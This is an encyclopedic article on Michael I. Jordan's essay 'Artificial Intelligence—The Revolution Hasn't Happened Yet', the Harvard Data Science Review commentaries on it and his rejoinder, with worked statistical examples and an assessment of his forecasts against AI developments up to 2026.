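# The 2019 Harvard Data Science Review debate on Michael I. Jordan's essay "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"

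## Jordan's essay and the journal issue that debated it

"Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" is an essay by Michael I. Jordan about what the phrase "artificial intelligence" (AI) covers and what it obscures. Jordan posted it on the blogging site Medium in April 2018, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* reprinted it in July 2019 with eleven commentaries and a rejoinder by Jordan. He argues that public discussion focuses on building a machine that thinks like a person, while engineers are already building very large systems of data and computation on which people's health, travel and money depend. He considers making those systems work safely the urgent task, and argues that it needs an engineering discipline that did not yet exist.

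Jordan trained in statistics and cognitive science. He taught at MIT from 1988 to 1998 and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is now emeritus. He also works in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. The BBVA Foundation gave him a Frontiers of Knowledge award in 2025. It credits him with helping to develop variational inference, a way of approximating answers that no available computer could calculate exactly, and with methods for spreading machine learning over thousands of computers.

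### From Medium to the journal

Within weeks of the essay's publication, Wright (2018) recommended it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 15 May post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. Wright highlighted Jordan's call for universities to bring the social sciences and humanities into the work. The roboticist Maja Matarić contributed to the post and a year later wrote one of the commentaries on the essay.

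The journal launched on 2 July 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Harvard Data Science Review Launches*. In MIT News' *MIT Press and Harvard Data Science Initiative launch the Harvard Data Science Review*, founding editor Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician, complained of the "hype and misinformation" that had come with the rise of data science and promised that the journal would cut through it. Jordan's essay, which argued that the AI revolution had not happened, suited that purpose well. Thirteen people wrote the eleven commentaries, which were listed that month in Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?*

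| Commentary by | Field |
|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics (MIT) |
| Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti | Statistics (Stanford) |
| Gregory Crane | Classics and digital humanities (Tufts) |
| David Donoho | Statistics (Stanford) |
| Maria Fasli | Computer science (Essex) |
| Barbara Grosz | AI, especially language and teamwork between agents (Harvard) |
| Andrew Lo | Financial economics (MIT) |
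| Maja Matarić | Robotics, especially robots that give social support (Southern California) |
| Brendan McCord | AI strategy (US Department of Defense) |
| Max Welling | Machine learning (Amsterdam) |
| Rebecca Willett | Statistics and computer science (Chicago) |

### The ultrasound

Jordan begins with a family story from about 2004. During his pregnant wife's ultrasound, a geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and told the couple that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test on fluid drawn from the womb with a needle, could show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but it had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

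Jordan looked for the source of these numbers. He found a British study from about ten years earlier, which had established that the spots, a build-up of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. He also noticed that the scanner at his wife's appointment had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. A sharper image can contain specks that the older machine would not have shown, and he told the geneticist that the spots were probably false positives. She answered that this explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and Jordan's wife gave birth to a healthy girl.

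Jordan uses the episode to introduce provenance, a term from database research that covers where data came from, what people inferred from them, and whether the inference holds in the present case. The British finding may have been sound for British patients on a 1990s scanner, but nobody had checked whether it still held on the new machine, and no part of the medical system was responsible for checking.

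A worked example, with illustrative figures that come from neither Jordan nor the British study, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 fetus in 400 has Down syndrome, which is odds of 1 to 399. A risk of 1 in 20 is odds of 1 to 19. To raise the odds that far, the spots must have a likelihood ratio of 399/19, or 21, meaning that they appear 21 times as often in affected fetuses as in healthy ones. This would be the case if 21% of affected fetuses and 1% of healthy ones had spots. Now suppose that the new scanner shows spots in five times as many healthy fetuses but in the same share of affected ones. Among 40,000 pregnancies, the results are as follows.

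| | Scanner in the study | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots (out of 100) | 21 | 21 |
| Healthy fetuses with spots (out of 39,900) | 399 | 1,995 |
| Likelihood ratio | 21 | 4.2 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | 1 in 20 | 1 in 96 |
| Expected deaths if every woman whose scan shows spots has amniocentesis | 1.4 | 6.7 |

A geneticist who keeps quoting 1 in 20 after the new scanner arrives overstates the risk almost fivefold, even if her arithmetic is correct. A larger study on the old scanner would not have helped her, because it would only have measured that scanner's likelihood ratio of 21 more precisely. With these numbers the spots still carry some information, and parents facing a risk of 1 in 96 might reasonably choose the test. Jordan, however, suspected that the spots were simply noise, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk drops back to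 1 in 400, below the chance that the test itself kills the fetus.

The story works better as an explanation than as evidence. The healthy birth is very weak evidence, because even if the true risk were 1 in 20, 19 out of 20 such pregnancies would end the same way. The geneticist's remark about the rise in diagnoses is stronger evidence, though it is one clinician's recollection. Jordan also claims that many thousands of people worldwide got the same diagnosis on the same day, that many of them chose amniocentesis, and that some babies died needlessly. He bases this on a back-of-the-envelope calculation that he does not show.

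Jordan returned to the idea of provenance in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), where he treats it as a way of handling the "when, where, and who" of data collection. He says uncertainty should grow when data come from the past, a distant place or a different source. All three were true of the British study in his wife's case.

### The history of a label

The problem at the ultrasound appointment involved drawing inferences from data and applying them to new cases, using methods closely related to what companies were selling as AI by 2018. Jordan gives a historical explanation for why no one there would have called it an AI problem.

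Most of what people called AI was machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide. In supervised learning, the most common kind, the computer learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged with the objects in them. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and keeps those that earn reward, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did over vast numbers of simulated moves.

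The phrase "artificial intelligence" is older than the success of these methods and came from a different research programme. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 proposal for a conference held at Dartmouth the next year, according to *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007), slightly earlier than the late 1950s date Jordan gives. Jordan writes that McCarthy wanted to set his work apart from that of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had named his own vision of intelligent systems "cybernetics". In a book review quoted in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), McCarthy wrote that one of his reasons for the phrase was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

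The two men also drew on different mathematics. Wiener's programme had close ties to statistics, control theory, information theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), whereas McCarthy stressed logic. Jordan argues that the progress of the following decades came mostly from Wiener's side. His best example is backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks by passing their errors backwards through the layers. It arose in control theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and one of its early uses was to optimize the thrust of the Apollo spacecraft. By about 2000, companies such as Amazon were using machine learning to detect fraud, predict supply-chain needs and recommend products, though hardly anyone called this AI. Jordan concludes that Wiener's agenda prevailed under McCarthy's term, "AI".

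How machine learning came to be called AI is the least certain part of the account. In the rejoinder, Jordan writes that machine learning began to give impressive results on tasks that imitate human abilities, and that someone then started to call it AI "because it sounded better". His "best bet" is that this was the public relations wing of a Californian technology company, but he offers no evidence. In 2025 he instead said that the fluent, human-seeming output of large language models brought the phrase back to prominence. Language models cannot have started the trend, since Jordan was already complaining about it in 2018, but they clearly entrenched it.

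As Jordan reports it, Lo, the financial economist, saw AI as a once unified field that was splintering under its own success and might come back together. Jordan replied that this was not the history he had lived through. But in 2025 he added that an AI researcher, Arthur Samuel, coined the phrase "machine learning" in 1959 and that statisticians and control theorists took it up only later, which gives Lo a little support. AI and machine learning were never as separate as the essay makes them look. Jordan still places himself in machine learning, however. Jordan (2025), in *Acceptance speech*, described his field as "machine learning, also referred to nowadays as AI", and the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), a podcast interview, introduce him as someone who has never thought of himself as an AI researcher.

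### What Jordan would say instead

Because one label now covers so much, Jordan proposes separate names for the different aims behind it.

Jordan uses the term "human-imitative AI" for McCarthy's original aim of building a machine that thinks at a human level and seems mentally, if not physically, like one of us. He regards this as a worthy scientific goal that remained far off, and he lists abilities that machines still lacked in 2018.

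Intelligence augmentation (IA) means using computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory and factual knowledge, machine translation extends the ability to communicate, and programs that generate sounds and images give artists a new palette. These tools can be useful without thinking like a person. The idea predates Jordan's essay. *Participatory AI* (2025) traces it to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, to J. C. R. Licklider's hope for a "symbiosis" of people and computers, and to Douglas Engelbart's work on tools for "augmenting human intellect".

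Jordan uses the term "intelligent infrastructure" (II) for webs of data, computation and physical things that support people at the scale of a society. He saw it beginning to appear in transportation, medicine, commerce and finance. His fullest example is a medical system that would carry data between doctors and devices in and around patients' bodies. It would combine these data with DNA, blood tests, population genetics and published drug research, so that what doctors learn from some patients can guide the care of others. The system would have to routinely track the provenance of its data. In 2004, such a system could have warned the geneticist that her figure of 1 in 20 came from data collected on a different machine.

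These names sort projects by purpose, and the same technique can serve any of them. A translation model is intelligence augmentation when a traveller uses it, but it would be human-imitative AI if its makers presented it as a step towards a machine that understands language, as they might. Readers sometimes miss this distinction. *Participatory AI* says Jordan argues that current AI systems pursue human-imitative AI, but his complaint in the essay was nearly the opposite. He wrote that most of the working systems came out of ordinary engineering problems, and that the label "AI" made them look like attempts at an artificial person.

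### Jordan's count of the replies

In his rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", Jordan wrote that many of the commentators seemed to agree strongly with his framing. He named McCord and Lo as two who did not, and thanked them for the chance to make himself clearer.

McCord held that the brain was the natural guide for researchers, and that Jordan contradicted himself by denying a revolution while describing revolutionary changes. Jordan replied that cheap data collection, computing as a utility and large-scale data analysis were revolutionary forces, but that a real revolution would consist of solutions to the problems they had raised, and those solutions were missing. This also explains his title. Lo wanted to model human frailties and design systems that make up for them. Jordan called this "perfectly reasonable" and classed it as intelligence augmentation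 under another name, suggesting "stupidity mitigation". If he is right, Lo's proposal fits inside the scheme that Lo supposedly rejected, which leaves McCord nearly alone in rejecting it.

Jordan wrote that he was "generally in agreement" with most of the other commentators. He singled out Donoho's commentary as particularly helpful, and he welcomed Fasli's remarks on what people still did better than machines, partly so that no one would read him as opposing research on human-imitative AI. This is Jordan's own count of who agreed with him, and it obscures some differences. For example, he accepted Welling's point that industry's involvement was essential, but then criticized companies that promise AI will solve problems it is "not remotely prepared to solve". Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, praised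 his call for a new engineering discipline but found "two important pieces of the story" missing, a lesson from history and a dimension of the engineering challenge. Jordan thought she was reviving an old quarrel between AI and the study of human-computer interaction, and he declined to take a side.

As an example of a false positive, Jordan then offered the theory that the debate splits by geography, with West Coast researchers sharing his views and East Coast researchers not. A machine testing millions of hypotheses would pick up and report this kind of pattern. Crane, who teaches in Massachusetts and whose commentary Jordan enjoyed, is a counterexample.

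## How close machines were to human-level intelligence

Jordan argued in 2018 that human-imitative AI was still far off. Whether he was right depends partly on what the successful systems of the time were doing. Donoho (2019) called it "recycled intelligence" in *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, a commentary that Jordan found particularly helpful.

### Recycled intelligence

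A supervised learning program learns from decisions people have recorded, such as tags on photographs, spam labels on emails or diagnoses written next to scans. It searches for a rule that reproduces those decisions, then applies the rule to cases nobody has looked at. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Donoho accepts that the program can score as well as people, or perhaps better, because recycled decisions are "immune to fatigue and impulse".

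A program trained on several experts' judgments can be more accurate than any of them if their errors are independent, but it will repeat errors they share. Suppose three tired radiologists each read a scan correctly 80% of the time and make errors independently. At least two of them are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, so a program that learned to reproduce their majority verdict would beat each of them. Now suppose all three learned from the same outdated textbook that certain spots signal disease. They would all misread scans with those spots in the same way, and so would the program. Donoho had this kind of risk in mind when he warned that recycled intelligence "may give systematically wrong answers". In Jordan's ultrasound story, software trained on the geneticist's reports would have kept giving a risk of 1 in 20 after the new scanner arrived.

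Donoho also denied that such systems augment people. "Recycled human intelligence does not deserve to be called augmented intelligence," he wrote, because it adds nothing to the range of things that humans can do. His example, as paraphrased by Conversable Economist, was the spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce a memorable error into an excellent and careful speller's text as to improve it. A poor speller presumably gains, since the program passes on what better spellers know.

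Donoho's standard is stricter than Jordan's. Jordan counts machine translation as intelligence augmentation, although translation programs learn largely from texts that people have already translated. He compares what one person can do with and without a tool, so a translation program that helps a traveller who cannot read Korean counts as augmentation. Donoho compares the program with what people can already do collectively, which includes reading Korean.

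### Trial and error

In his rejoinder, Jordan called Donoho's phrase "spot-on" for supervised learning but pointed out that AlphaGo learned differently, through what he called "trial-and-error-with-simulator intelligence". Nobody had to know the right move in advance, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

AlphaGo was a less pure example than Jordan made it sound, because its developer, DeepMind, first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players and then had it improve by playing against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games in 2017.

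Companies train today's language models in the same two stages as the first AlphaGo, but on a far larger scale. They first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, which is recycled intelligence in Donoho's sense. They then apply reinforcement learning, often to tasks where a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. The models therefore both recycle human intelligence and learn by trial and error. Copying recorded decisions is unlikely to take a system far beyond the people who made them, but trial and error can when there is a reliable way to score the results.

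Jordan's later account is closer to Donoho's. In a 2025 podcast interview, *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI, humble genius* (Thriving on Overload), he said that a language model's input came from billions of people and that its users are "interacting with a collective". He said the computer amplifies what many of those people agree on and forms abstractions from it. This account describes the first stage of training better than the second.

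Recycling alone cannot easily explain some of the mathematics of 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. The model failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised this bound to 67.2%. It drew on decades of published research, so part of the achievement is recycled. But no one had recorded the new bound, and it extends what people collectively know, so it meets even Donoho's standard for augmentation.

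### What Brooks and Fasli found missing

Jordan doubted that either recycling or trial and error was solving the problem McCarthy had set for AI, and he could not explain why many companies thought they were close to solving it. He reported that Brooks, the MIT roboticist, was equally puzzled and had discussed what both kinds of intelligence lacked.

Brooks had discussed similar issues in an earlier Robohub essay about deep learning, *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*. He wrote that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, gives a machine no intent or overarching goals. He added that it does not help a machine explain how it knows something, work out what follows from that knowledge, tell when the knowledge applies, or consider what would happen if it were false. In Jordan's ultrasound story, a system that could tell when its knowledge applied would have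 checked whether a finding from one scanner held on another.

Jordan quotes Fasli, the computer scientist at Essex, as saying that humans deal with uncertainty "pretty well" and can "apply learnings from one problem to a completely different domain". The contrast with machines was fair in 2019, when AlphaGo could only play Go, but it is much weaker now. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed results by OpenAI's Astra model in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. These fields share methods of proof, so they are not completely different domains, but the same general-purpose models also write software and hold conversations. Some of this breadth may come from the range of the training data more than from generalization, because few domains are new to a model trained on text about almost everything, whereas people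 often face new ones.

### Forces and solutions

McCord's charge that Jordan contradicted himself about "revolution" depends on what the word means. The scanner in Jordan's story illustrates his distinction between revolutionary forces and solutions to the problems they create. The scanner's sharper images were a new force in medicine, but nobody had solved the problem of the false positives that came with them.

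With this distinction, Jordan does not contradict himself, but his standard for a revolution is unusual. Historians date the Industrial Revolution by the spread of steam power and factories rather than by the later safety laws and sewers that dealt with the consequences. By that ordinary usage, McCord had a point, and the forces Jordan described were already a revolution. Jordan also objected to calling it an *AI* revolution. Candès, Duchi and Sabatti supported him on this and were content to call the whole phenomenon "data science".

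Others can at least check Jordan's standard where he named the problems. His essay listed four that human-imitative AI had not solved: bringing meaning and reasoning into systems that process language, inferring and representing causality, representing uncertainty in a form that computers can handle, and building systems that formulate and pursue long-term goals.

### The four problems in 2026

Progress is clearest in reasoning. Axios reported that Claude's new bound on the zeros was a major advance on work going back decades. Each step of such a result has to follow from the earlier ones, so a system that can produce such a result can reason in any sense that matters for mathematics.

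Understanding is harder to measure, because researchers have no agreed way to tell a system that grasps what words mean from one that only uses them correctly. Jordan may no longer consider this the important question. The notes to his 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk list "Predictability beats faux understanding" as a topic.

Success in mathematics is little evidence that a machine can reason about causes, because a proof establishes what follows from assumptions, not what causes what. A program that finds spots and Down syndrome together has found a correlation. To explain why diagnoses rose at the clinic, someone had to consider what would have happened without the new scanner. A language model that answers such a question well may be reusing one of the many causal explanations in its training text. A convincing test would need a case that nobody had explained before and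 an experiment to check the model's answer.

A system that represented its own uncertainty well could distinguish its well-supported answers from its guesses. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that Brooks considers language models "masterful bullshitters" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, need not think he knows the truth.

Jordan's complaint is more technical. He wants answers to come with error bars, ranges as wide as the evidence warrants. In the 2025 interview he said that language models tend to be "oversure" and then completely reverse their answers within a conversation. The notes to the 2026 interview also refer to the missing error bars in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and to a partial remedy Jordan helped develop, called prediction-powered inference.

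The method uses a small number of real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. Suppose a program predicts that 30% of 10,000 proteins have some property. A laboratory then tests another 400. The program predicts that 30% of these have the property too, but the laboratory finds it in only 24%, because the program wrongly predicted it in 32 proteins and missed it in 8. The method subtracts the average error of 6 percentage points from the program's original estimate, giving 24%. It calculates the margin of error from the variation in both the predictions and the errors.

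| Basis of the estimate | Share with the property | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Laboratory tests alone | 24% | ±4.2 points |
| Predictions corrected by the tests | 24% | ±3.2 points |

The predictions alone give a precise but wrong answer. With the correction, they narrow the laboratory's margin of error by about a quarter. The correction does not make the program better at estimating its own uncertainty. Statisticians calculate the error bars separately, and they can do so only where someone has made real measurements.

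**Long-term goals.** Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, rewrote the Bun software project in another programming language in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines, so they converted an average of nearly 50,000 lines a day. Claude could not have done this if it lost track of its goal after an hour.

Jordan's problem involved both formulating goals and pursuing them, though, and the rewrite bears only on pursuing them. People had formulated Claude's goal, and the existing program already specified in detail what the new one should do. Claude's August work in mathematics comes a little closer to formulating a goal, since it was told to attack the Riemann hypothesis and made headway on a neighbouring problem. Axios reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, saw in that work an ability to do interesting research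 "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Still, neither case shows a machine choosing a goal and pursuing it for years, as a person does with a career.

### "For the foreseeable future"

Jordan predicted in the essay that "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations. He gave no date, but most readers in 2018 would have taken the phrase to cover at least the next decade. Less than nine years later, a machine extended what mathematicians could prove about one of their most famous problems, so the forecast has failed if it was about abstract reasoning in general.

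Jordan's forecast is somewhat easier to defend if the words "about real-world situations" are read as excluding mathematical proof. A proof follows fixed rules and others can check every step, but a doctor who wonders whether an old study applies to a new machine has neither advantage. On this narrower reading, the forecast is in doubt but has not clearly failed. Jordan inferred from the forecast that people and computers would have to work together on pressing problems. Claude's August work partly fits that conclusion, since a person chose the problem and the model built on mathematicians' research.

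Other statements from the debate are too vague to score. Jordan wrote in the rejoinder that "we are currently very far" from understanding thought, but nobody has a way to measure that distance, and a machine could prove theorems without helping anyone understand thought. Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, more helpfully listed seven capabilities that AI could hardly manage, though he acknowledged that they became "fuzzier and fuzzier" down the list.

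### The Turing test

In his rejoinder, Jordan suspected that companies selling AI would soon stage a "public relations spectacle" announcing that they had solved the Turing test, and he proposed retiring the test before this could happen. He granted that it had been useful philosophically and historically, but he thought that it "incentivizes fakery" and is a poor measure of progress in an engineering discipline.

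The announcement came almost six years later, in March 2025, from two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported two randomized experiments on separate groups of people, with plans registered in advance. Each participant held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and then judged which was the person. If participants could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

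| System | Share of trials in which participants took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three-quarters of the time. Their preference for LLaMa was too small to distinguish from chance. Jones and Bergen called the results the first evidence of any system passing a standard three-party Turing test. An earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), also came from San Diego.

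Jordan was therefore right that someone would claim success but wrong about who, and it took longer than "soon" suggests. The results also support his case for retiring the test. The winning model had instructions to act like a person, which is close to what he meant by fakery. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in what users type and learns nothing, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. A test that cannot separate those two is a poor measure of engineering progress. When Anthropic publicized Claude's abilities in August 2026, it chose a theorem, which is much harder to fake than a conversation.

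### Jordan and Brooks on human-level AI today

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks says that in surveys about human-level AI he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. If that expert expected it in 70 years, Brooks would be predicting 700 to 1,400 years. He offers an analogy in support but admits that he held the belief first and found the analogy afterwards, which makes it weak support. Progress by 2026 cannot refute a forecast that long, but it makes the reasons behind the forecast more important.

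Jordan has changed his position more. In remarks to *IEEE Spectrum* quoted by Mind Matters (2021), he rejected the idea that computers contain intelligent thought that competes with people: "We don't have that, but people are talking as if we do." By August 2025 he was less definite, telling Thriving on Overload, "I don't know if we have thought in a computer." He described language models as "brute force" but conceded that at their present scale the approach "really is better than one would have thought".

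He still rejected the case for superintelligence, which he summarized as people working out human intelligence, putting it into silicon and then scaling it up. He accepted the scaling step but said that nobody had completed the first one. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have explained intelligence, but it is weaker as a forecast of what machines will do. Without first explaining intelligence, companies trained models on text and rewarded success, and the models became capable in ways that their makers only partly understand.

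By May 2026 Jordan mainly objected to the goal of human-level intelligence itself. According to the notes to his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he considers AGI, or artificial general intelligence, "mostly a PR term". He prefers to think of AI as an economic system with many participants, and he rejects the idea of companies racing towards a single superior mind. More capable models would not by themselves resolve his objection, since a machine can match human reasoning and still be the wrong goal.

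## Whether the human mind is the right model, and Jordan's case for markets

Jordan's doubts about human-imitative AI as a goal go back to his 2018 essay, where he argued that success in it is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure. That would mean engineers can build good systems without first building an artificial person, and that a machine could match a person while the larger system around it still failed.

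### The driver and the chemist

Jordan used the self-driving car to argue that imitating human intelligence would not be enough. He expected a future transport system to look more like air traffic control, where controllers coordinate many aircraft, than like today's roads, where each inattentive driver looks ahead and decides alone. Coordinating traffic this way would take huge amounts of data and statistical modelling, and a car that only drove like a person would contribute little.

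As of 2026, driverless taxis have not developed as Jordan forecast. Each car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, relies on a detailed map, an onboard computer and its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo's software assigns cars to passengers, and its staff can give guidance when a car's software can't resolve a situation, but nobody coordinates the cars with the rest of the traffic. Waymo has in effect built an artificial driver, though not a close imitation of a human one, since radar and lidar detect things that human eyes cannot. Jordan credited Candès, Duchi and Sabatti with the point that machines that imitate people inherit their limits.

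The argument behind the forecast has held up better. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent staff so many confirmation requests at once that some replies came late. The system supporting the cars could not cope, even though the cars could drive competently.

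To show that human-level AI is not necessary, Jordan asked whether people who wanted chemical factories should first have created an artificial chemist to work out how to build them. Chemical engineering did not develop that way. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he gave the closer example of the supply-chain models that Amazon was already using around 2000. They predicted such things as whether ships in the Indian Ocean would run late and delay parts. No person could follow the whole supply chain, and on whether the system understood logistics, Jordan said "who cares". Amazon's deliveries are good evidence that useful infrastructure can be built without human-level AI.

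Leading AI companies are now trying to build automated AI researchers, which are a version of Jordan's artificial chemist. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

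One technique is a small sample, and Owen and Bye note that AI can already do much of the software engineering that AI research requires. Still, the result suggests that anyone who needs a new method today should hire people. But Jordan's argument didn't depend on an artificial chemist being impossible. In 2018, waiting for one would have been a poor way to get a factory. If companies build an artificial chemist, using it could become the quickest way, and the analogy would be much weaker.

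### McCord's objection and the Martians

In a passage that Jordan quotes, McCord said he took the brain as a guide because "it is exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

Neural networks give him some support, since their inventors took the idea of many simple connected units from biology, though little else. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the perceptron, an early network that read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would appear on the left or the right. Its units were neurons "only in spirit", and Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, points out that real neurons are living cells with DNA and specialized structures. Jordan stressed in his history that the procedure used to train today's networks came from control theory.

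Jordan answered McCord with a science-fiction story in which Martian engineers, unhappy with their clunky computers, look to Earth for something intelligent to copy. They notice human brains, but each neuron is a complicated cell of interacting proteins, membranes and ions, and a brain connects roughly a hundred billion of them through branching fibres. The intelligence comes from the network, and the Martians cannot work out its principles. They also reflect that humans evolved to do some things well and others poorly, and that Martian problems may be among those humans handle poorly.

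Then they notice that, day after day, nearly every restaurant in a city has all the ingredients for its dishes. Cooks, wholesalers, farmers and lorry drivers keep the kitchens stocked by making local decisions, each with only a small part of the information. Jordan considers this system intelligent "by any reasonable definition". It is adaptable and robust, works at small and large scale, and has run for thousands of years. Its principles are also less mysterious than the brain's. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in 1945 that prices let people act on knowledge that no central planner could collect.

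McCord could reply that a market consists of people. A cook sees that the onions are running low, and a wholesaler guesses that a heatwave will sell salad. The restaurants would close without their judgment, so the market looks like a way of combining human intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Jordan partly anticipated this when he wrote that many market decisions do not require much of the human, so engineers could mimic the simple decisions and concentrate on the overall system. A program that reordered onions whenever the stock fell below two sacks would be enough on most days, but it would be less useful when the cook had to decide whether customers would like a new dish.

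McCord asked what should be the researcher's "guiding light". On this reading, Jordan's example of a market meets the objection, because a guide only has to offer principles that researchers can use. A market would not be a substitute for the brain if McCord wanted something that can take a question and reason its way to an answer. Researchers can still use the brain as a guide too, and Jordan called the scientific study of the brain one of the grandest challenges that science has undertaken.

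*How AI Fails Us*, which Jordan later co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, makes the stronger claim that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous when it is "social and relational". The Martian story shows only that some intelligence belongs to groups, which is compatible with a single mind or machine having plenty of its own.

### When everyone gets the same advice

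Jordan wanted to add economics to the blend of computer science and statistics that people were calling AI, and he used recommendation systems to show what the blend lacked. If two customers buy many of the same books, a website recommends to one of them what the other has bought. Thousands of people can get the same recommendation without harm, because the publisher can print more copies. An app that recommends the fastest route to the airport is useful to a few drivers, but because roads have limited room, it creates a traffic jam if most of the city follows it.

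Suppose 100 drivers are going to the airport (these figures are illustrative and not Jordan's). Road A takes 20 + 0.5x minutes if x of them use it, and road B always takes 50 minutes. A naive app sends everyone to A because it takes 20 minutes when empty, and each trip then takes 70 minutes.

The total time is x(20 + 0.5x) + 50(100 − x) minutes, which is lowest when x is 30. Road A then takes 35 minutes. But drivers won't split this way if the roads are free, because anyone on B could save time by switching. They would keep switching until 60 of them were on A and both roads took 50 minutes.

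Suppose also that 30 of the drivers are in a hurry and value a minute at $1, while the other 70 value it at $0.20. The last column of the table shows the total cost of travel time for all 100 drivers.

| Arrangement | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Total minutes | Cost of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App sends everyone to A | 100 | 70 | 7,000 | $3,080 |
| Drivers see live travel times and choose | 60 | 50 | 5,000 | $2,200 |
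| App picks 30 drivers for A at random | 30 | 35 | 4,550 | $2,002 on average |
| Toll on A of between $3 and $15 | 30 | 35 | 4,550 | $1,750 |

Road A saves 15 minutes when 30 drivers use it. That is worth $15 to a driver in a hurry and $3 to anyone else, so any toll between those amounts attracts exactly the drivers in a hurry. The app needs data on how quickly A fills up, but not on which drivers are in a hurry. It can find a suitable toll by raising the price until only 30 drivers choose the road.

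Most of the time saved comes from coordination, which live travel times or a random assignment could also provide. But the toll also puts the people in the most hurry on the fast road, which a random assignment cannot do. Jordan thought large technology companies were wrong to assume that the computer should work out what users want by gathering as much data about them as possible. He replied that no company could gather enough to know how much of a hurry someone is in today, and that people would not want it to try. He still held this view in 2026, when he told Machine Learning Street Talk that a system should let people express preferences from the bottom up, "in the moment".

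### Two-way markets and who can pay

Jordan's proposal goes further than a toll. He wants two-way markets, in which recommendation systems help each side see and choose the other. He imagines street segments bidding for drivers while drivers decide how much a faster route is worth to them that day. For restaurants, a recommendation system would use a diner's tastes, budget and location to pick a few options from tens of thousands, and it would show restaurants suitable diners in the same way. Restaurants with empty tables could make offers and full ones could stay out, so the system would not send everyone to the same restaurant.

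In 2019 Jordan complained that few people had any direct connection to those who make their music. He later offered United Masters as an example of a remedy. He sits on the music company's board and helped design its market, which links musicians and listeners to brands that need songs. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid immediately, and other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the musician. Jordan reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up and says the system has created jobs. The number of sign-ups shows that musicians want such a market, but not how many earn a living from it.

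A problem with paying for priority is that willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need. In the illustration, a driver who values a minute at $1 may be late for a flight or may simply be rich. A cleaner who will lose her job if she is late may be unable to afford a $10 toll. Jordan tends to stress need. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that airline passengers will pay different prices "not just because they have lot of money" but because they have needs. That is true, but an airline cannot tell need from wealth from a ticket sale, and it sorts passengers mainly to increase revenue.

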